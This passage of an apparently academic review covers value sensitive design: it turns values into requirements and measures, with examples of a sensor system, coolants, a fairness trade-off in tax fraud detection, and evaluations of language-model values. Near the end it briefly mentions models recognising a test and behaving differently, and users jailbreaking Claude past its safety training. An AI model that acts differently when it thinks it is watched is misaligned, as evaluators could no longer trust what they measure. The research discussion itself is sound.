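These last two decisions give the third value little weight. A rule that always follows the most worrying sign will send more people to the doctor, and the group had refused to count staff shortages as a reason to send fewer. That may well be right for COPD, where the participants thought shortages were uncommon. But the participants were two clinicians and a pharmacist, and a health insurer or a patient waiting for another kind of care might have objected. Ziegfeld and colleagues present the workshops as a trial of the method, not as guidance for the app, and they have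 yet to work out how to turn such discussions into numbers for a mathematical model.

### Rules that software can check

Other recent work has a similar structure. In *Value Grounding*, the first layer of *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025), designers translate values into measurable indicators, enforceable constraints and design requirements, with fairness in medical triage as the example. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) comes from software engineering and does not cite van de Poel, but it also works down from values in steps. It adds a bottom level that a computer can check for contradictions.

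Their example is a body sensor network, a set of wearable sensors that monitor a patient's vital signs and detect emergencies. They start with the principle of autonomy and use consent as a practical stand-in for it. From this they derive a "normative goal", to monitor only the vital signs the patient has authorized, and then tasks such as explaining the purpose of the monitoring and obtaining consent. Software translates the goals and tasks into rules of the form "when this happens, then do that", with optional exceptions and time limits. One rule requires the system to explain any change in its behavior within two minutes.

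A second program looks for situations in which the rules cannot all hold. It found one in which a patient reduces her consent while the system is monitoring her outdoors. One rule then forbids the system to continue outdoor tracking, and another requires it to finish any tracking it has started, so the controller could not obey both. In a hand-drawn hierarchy, these two requirements would probably be on different branches, and a designer could easily miss the conflict.

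Silva Junior and colleagues then held a negotiation session with two experts in requirements engineering and the engineer of the sensor system. The engineer explained that switching off the physical sensors would compromise the system. The group agreed to anonymize the data and change how the system transmits them. It also removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking.

This respecification looks doubtful. The chain started from a goal about autonomy, and removing a patient's name from the data does not honor her decision to withdraw consent. By settling for anonymity, the group replaced privacy as control with privacy as secrecy, and no patient took part in the session. The participants also took the sensors as given, though they might have asked whether it was possible to build sensors that a patient can switch off. The software cannot detect any of these problems, because it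 checks whether the rules are consistent with one another and not whether they are adequate to the value above them.

The five proposals described in detail fill the levels as follows.

| Proposal | Top | Middle | Bottom | Use of van de Poel's hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aizenberg and van den Hoven | EU Charter values, with dignity at the root | Properties the system should have, such as informed consent | Technical and social requirements, such as opt-in | Yes |
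| Verdiesen | Accountability | Transparent decisions, insight into the algorithm | Displays and downloadable records | Yes |
| Umbrello and van de Poel | UN goals, EU values for AI, values from the context | Seven principles of AI for social good | Criteria to meet as far as possible, and constraints | Yes |
| Ziegfeld and colleagues | Values from a workshop | Measurable contributors, such as pain | Acceptable ranges for the app's advice | Starting point only |
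| Silva Junior and colleagues | Principles such as autonomy | Normative goals | Tasks and rules that software can check | Similar structure only |

### Evidence from use

None of these proposals includes a comparison of a system designed this way with one that was not. Umbrello and van de Poel leave the effectiveness of their approach to later research. Stiehle, Funke and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Value-Based Platforms*, cite a recent systematic review that found only two studies on how to get from abstract values to concrete requirements.

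The evidence from practice that does exist concerns value sensitive design more broadly. Giesbers, Rijswijk and colleagues (2025), in *A robot with human values*, applied it in a case study of a robotic system for the agri-food sector. They found that it broadened the technical researchers' view of non-technical requirements, but that five things limited its use:

- It was unclear how to deal with conflicting values.
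- It was unclear when in a project to apply the approach.
- The approach was less effective when the technology was outsourced.
- It did not account for how values depend on time and context.
- Putting the values into operation was a problem in itself.

Van de Poel has answers to some of these points, such as his four strategies for value conflicts and his insistence that specification depends on context. But no improvement to the diagram would solve the outsourcing problem, because a team that buys a component can write requirements for it but cannot easily change how the supplier built it. The same would apply to a company that builds a product on another firm's AI model.

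Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, studied how designers move from a value to a concrete design. They asked 18 professional designers to choose one value from a list of ten and spend 20 minutes sketching an AI product for designers, with help from tools such as ChatGPT, and then interviewed them. Sixteen struggled to turn their value into concrete ideas. One wanted to support users' creativity but could not say what that meant for an interface. Thirteen tended to accept the AI's suggestions too early because the suggestions sounded technically competent and seemed to fit the value.

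The designers were better at noticing that something was wrong. One felt that the AI's ideas for giving users agency created only an appearance of choice, but could not explain why. If this holds more generally, a team that cannot work out which norms belong under "autonomy" in a hierarchy could start with designs it would reject and ask which norm each one breaks. Aizenberg and van den Hoven do something like this when they explain dignity through humiliation.

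However, the study only weakly supports such a method. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues stress that the exercise was not a value sensitive design process, and that spotting harms did not reliably lead to concepts in line with the chosen value. The study also had no comparison group working without AI, so the tools may not have caused the designers' difficulties. The designers also missed some large problems when looking for harms. One designer chose autonomy as the value but sketched a tool that automatically checks design decisions against set standards, with no visible way for the user to overrule it.

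## Measuring a value and checking what a learning system does

Two designs can meet the same design requirement and still differ in how safe or private they are, so engineers need something they can measure to compare them. Van de Poel therefore distinguishes specification, which yields the requirements, from operationalisation, which attaches measurable attributes to a value. Either can go wrong without the other. For example, a team may write adequate requirements and then use a poor measure to choose among the designs that meet them.

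### What a flammability class measures

The engineers who looked for a replacement for the coolant CFC 12 needed measures of health, safety and sustainability. For health they used the two toxicity classes in the industry's standards, and for safety they used three flammability classes. For sustainability they used two numbers, a coolant's potential to deplete ozone (relative to CFC 12) and its potential to warm the climate (relative to carbon dioxide). They could then compare the candidates in a table.

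Each of these measures leaves something out. Two coolants in the same flammability class can differ in how easily they burn, because a class covers everything between two thresholds. A finer measure, such as the lowest concentration in air at which a coolant ignites, would still measure only flammability. The safety of people in a kitchen also depends on how much coolant the refrigerator holds, whether it leaks and whether there is a spark nearby. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what people want to measure. When German manufacturers turned to the explosion risk of the whole refrigerator, they changed the measure of safety as well as the requirement.

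A measurement can be precise and still lack construct validity. Van de Poel, writing with a colleague, gives the example of a mercury thermometer, which works well in a pan of water but not in a single drop. There the mercury holds more heat than the water does, so the reading reflects the temperature of the surrounding air. Physicists can discover this because they have a well-tested theory of heat and other instruments to check against. No comparable theory connects flammability to safety, so the choice of attributes depends on further value judgements about what matters in safety and how much. Van de Poel therefore doubts that anyone can measure moral values objectively. He does not think the choice of attributes is arbitrary, though, because technical codes and standards can express a reasoned consensus. That is a fair defence, but the consensus on coolants changed only after Greenpeace,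 an outsider to the industry, challenged it.

Engineers face another problem when one value has several attributes. If a coolant scores 0.05 on ozone depletion and 1,500 on warming, adding the two gives 1,500.05, and ozone hardly counts. If warming is expressed in thousands, the total is 1.55 and ozone counts for more, although the coolant is the same. Any total therefore depends on a decision about how much warming is as bad as a given amount of ozone loss. If engineers avoid that decision by only ranking the coolants on each attribute, Arrow's theorem applies again, now within a single value.

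### A tax office that wants to avoid bias

Designers of a machine-learning system can control its inputs and still not know what it has learned. Umbrello and van de Poel imagine a tax department that trains a neural network to select tax returns for extra scrutiny. Its inputs might include the amount owed, the exemptions claimed, earlier suspicions of fraud, and the taxpayer's age, sex and address. The network could learn to imitate experienced officials, or it could learn from results if the department reports which of the returns it examined were fraudulent.

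One obvious value here is freedom from bias. Friedman and Nissenbaum call a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. A designer working down a values hierarchy might require that the network not use ethnicity or proxies for it, such as postal codes. These requirements help, but bias can still enter if the training data are unrepresentative or the officials whom the network imitates are prejudiced. Even if the designers rule out these sources too, the network may behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote. Umbrello and van de Poel call such bias emergent, because nobody intended or foresaw it, and opaque, because people may not be able to find it by inspecting the network.

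Their case is imaginary, but in 2019 the economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker described a similar real one. They ran a gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and technology on a social network that auctioned its advertising space. Fewer women than men saw it. Companies selling products bid more for the attention of young women, which made it more expensive to show them any advertisement, and this was enough to produce the gap without a rule about gender in the algorithm.

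Designers therefore have to look for bias in what a system does as well as in its inputs. This complicates the first requirement, because a tax office that deletes all its data on ethnicity cannot easily check whether the detector treats ethnic groups alike. It may need the data for an audit even if the network never uses them. Umbrello and van de Poel suggest that the algorithm could optimize for fairness as well as for finding fraud. But then someone has to express fairness as a number, and there are several ways to do that.

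### Three measures of fairness

In an invented example, a fraud detector screens two groups of 100 taxpayers. Group A contains 50 fraudsters and group B contains 20. In both groups the detector catches 80% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 10% of the honest filers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 50 | 20 |
| Honest filers | 50 | 80 |
| Fraudsters flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Honest filers flagged | 5 | 8 |
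| All people flagged | 45 | 24 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 89% | 67% |

The error rates are equal, so an honest filer is equally likely to be wrongly flagged in either group. But a flag is less reliable in group B, where a third of the flagged people are honest, compared with a ninth in group A. And if fairness means examining both groups equally often, the detector is unfair to group A, because it flags 45 people there and only 24 in group B.

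Adjusting the detector to remove one disparity creates another. To make flags as reliable in group B as in group A while still catching 16 fraudsters in group B, the designers would have to reduce that group's wrong flags from eight to two. An honest filer in group A would then be four times as likely to get a wrong flag as one in group B (10% against 2.5%).

This does not depend on the particular numbers. If *p* is the share of fraudsters in a group, *t* the share of fraudsters whom the detector catches and *f* the share of honest filers whom it wrongly flags, then

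share of correct flags = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the result still rises with *p*. A detector that catches some fraudsters can then be equally reliable for both groups only if the groups have the same rate of fraud or it never flags an honest person. In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, published more general results about fairness criteria that cannot all hold at once.

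In a values hierarchy, each of the three measures could belong to a different norm under the value of freedom from bias. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but someone still has to decide which norm matters most for a tax office. Equal error rates seem a good choice if the main concern is the burden on honest people. If officials treat a flag as strong evidence, its reliability matters more.

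The example also assumes the true number of fraudsters is known, but a real tax office knows only about the fraud it has found. If it has examined group A more closely for years, it has probably found more fraud there, and a network trained on those results may send inspectors back to the same group. Detected fraud may then be a poor measure of actual fraud, in which case the calculated error rates will be wrong too.

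### When a system embodies a value

In 2020 van de Poel took an account of what it means for a technology to embody a value and extended it to AI. He distinguishes the value that designers intend, the value the system embodies and the value that results in practice. A system embodies a value if it was designed for that value and if, because of that design, using it properly serves the value. A sea dike, for example, embodies safety. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, even though its makers intended it to. A bread knife does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that, although someone could use it to kill.

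On Van de Poel's account, a single bad outcome does not settle whether a system embodies a value. A fatal crash does not prove that a self-driving car is unsafe, because misuse or exceptional circumstances may have caused it. He also counts people and institutions as parts of an AI system, and does not require every part to embody the value. In the tax office, requiring an official to review each flag could contribute to freedom from bias even if the network alone does not.

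Van de Poel considers a recommender system that regularly draws its users into filter bubbles, although nobody designed it to. Because the harm is unintended, he would say only that the system fails to embody certain positive values, not that it embodies a disvalue. Once such harm keeps happening, the designers have an obligation to redesign the system. Although a taxpayer wrongly flagged by a biased detector may find this too lenient on its makers, they get no credit for good intentions either. A biased detector does not embody freedom from bias, however carefully its makers removed the postal codes.

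### Monitoring the system and the value

Van de Poel wants designers to monitor a learning system for as long as people use it, partly because it may lose, or "disembody", a value they built in. His distinction between intended, embodied and realised values can help them decide what to do about a problem. If officials treat every flag as proof of guilt, the office may only need to change how they use the detector. If the network has learned a biased rule, the designers have to change the network. If honest people wait months for a refund while the office examines their returns, the designers may have to add a value they had not considered. Van de Poel also suggests giving a system some rules that it cannot change as it learns.

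Monitoring also matters for products that do not learn. The Delft Design for Values Institute reports that a listener at the 2018 lecture brought up efficient light bulbs, which saved less energy than expected because buyers installed more lamps. Each bulb met its requirement, but one can judge the value behind it, sustainability, only by looking at the whole system. Van de Poel thought that his specification method would probably still work for such systems, but that assessing the values would be harder.

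Values can also change while a product stays the same. In 2018 van de Poel proposed a taxonomy of such changes in *Design for value change*. His 2024 chapter lists five kinds:

1. A new value emerges or becomes more prominent, as sustainability did in the second half of the twentieth century.
2. An existing value becomes relevant to a technology for which people had considered it irrelevant, perhaps because the technology had unexpected consequences.
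3. The relative importance of values changes.
4. The best conception of a value changes, as when Google Glass drew attention to spatial privacy.
5. The specification of a value changes, as it did with the floor area for hens.

TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* gives the internet as an example. Its designers built it to store information indefinitely, but many people now want some of that information forgotten.

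A fixed indicator can show that a system is drifting, but it is less useful for detecting changes in values. A tax office could find equal error rates every year and not notice that the public has come to care more about how reliable a flag is. Where nobody can predict such a change, van de Poel sees a case for better monitoring and for designs that people can adjust later. He also asks whether a change in values is desirable. If monitoring shows that people have come to care less about privacy, designers should not necessarily protect it less.

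### Values in language models

Unlike a tax detector, which answers one question, a language model may give career advice in one conversation and discuss politics in the next. Researchers have tried to measure the values in its answers from the top down, with test questions derived from a list of values, and from the bottom up, by observing ordinary use.

Yang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *ABench*, took the first approach. They chose 16 core values for a Chinese context, such as freedom, justice and harmony, and divided them into 158 more specific ones. Experts then wrote 2,895 questions, each of which gives the model a role and contains a trap. In one, the model plays a police captain whose governor wants voters in border counties to pass a security check before voting, and it is asked to argue for the plan. A good answer rejects the plan as unconstitutional.

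A language model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, wrote a scoring guide with weighted criteria for each question, based on an expert's reference answer. It then scored the answers from 0 to 100, and human experts took over when repeated scores varied too much. Of the 16 models tested, all since overtaken by newer ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 came first with about 86, Kimi K2 Thinking came second with 56, and most scored below 45.

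As with the coolants, the total score depends on weights, and here a language model chose them, with human spot checks. Yang and colleagues had two other models rescore a sample of answers from six of the models tested, and the ranking stayed the same. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on one judge, but weaker evidence of construct validity, since judges can agree about an answer without measuring the value in question.

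On some questions, a low score may reflect obedience or a gap in legal knowledge as well as a failure to uphold a value. One question asks for a letter in which an ageing football captain demands a place in the starting team, although he has become a liability according to the data. Most models got zero on this question, which counts towards benevolence, because they wrote the letter as instructed. But a person could draft such a letter for someone else without lacking benevolence. On the question about voters, even capable models often failed to cite the Chinese laws that the plan would violate. Yang and colleagues do not present the test as a measure of universal ethics.

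In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied values in actual use. They sampled 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in February 2025 and kept 308,210 in which the answers required substantial interpretation. A Claude model identified 3,307 values that appeared to guide the answers. Helpfulness and professionalism each appeared in about 23% of the conversations and transparency in 17%. Other values were tied to particular topics, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice. Human reviewers checking the method found that the extracted values matched the conversations 98.8% of the time.

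Huang and colleagues arranged these values in a four-level hierarchy, using software to group similar ones. A link in their hierarchy therefore marks similarity, whereas a link in van de Poel's means that one element is there for the sake of another. Huang and colleagues also counted anything that seemed to guide an answer, including rare cases of "dominance" and "amorality", which van de Poel would not call values. Including these cases was useful because they pointed to possible jailbreaks, in which users had got around the model's safety training.

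The method measures the values a model expresses. An answer that displays transparency may still be false, and may leave the person who asked no better off. Huang and colleagues also used Claude to judge Claude, which they acknowledge may bias the results, for instance towards finding helpfulness.

A different weakness of test sets is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently. Some recent models generate text saying they suspect a test. The football captain's letter would be fairly easy to recognize as one. If models answer such questions more carefully than ordinary requests, measuring affects the result, as it does with the thermometer in the drop of water. The *ABench* scores do not show whether this happened.

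Observing ordinary conversations largely avoids this problem, but it is possible only after release. To protect privacy, Huang and colleagues also removed any feature that appeared in only one or a few conversations, so their method could miss a rare and serious failure.

*ABench* tests whether a model still behaves well when someone tries to mislead it, and *Values in the Wild* records the values a model expresses in use, but neither shows that a model embodies a value in van de Poel's sense. To show that good behavior results from the design, researchers would also need to compare the model with, for example, a version that lacked the relevant training. Van de Poel recommends testing whether a prototype realizes the intended value when people use it properly, but he wrote in 2024 that there were no good methods for validating whether a design embeds its intended values. He added that without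 such methods, it is very hard to judge whether approaches such as privacy-by-design and ethics-by-design achieve their aims.
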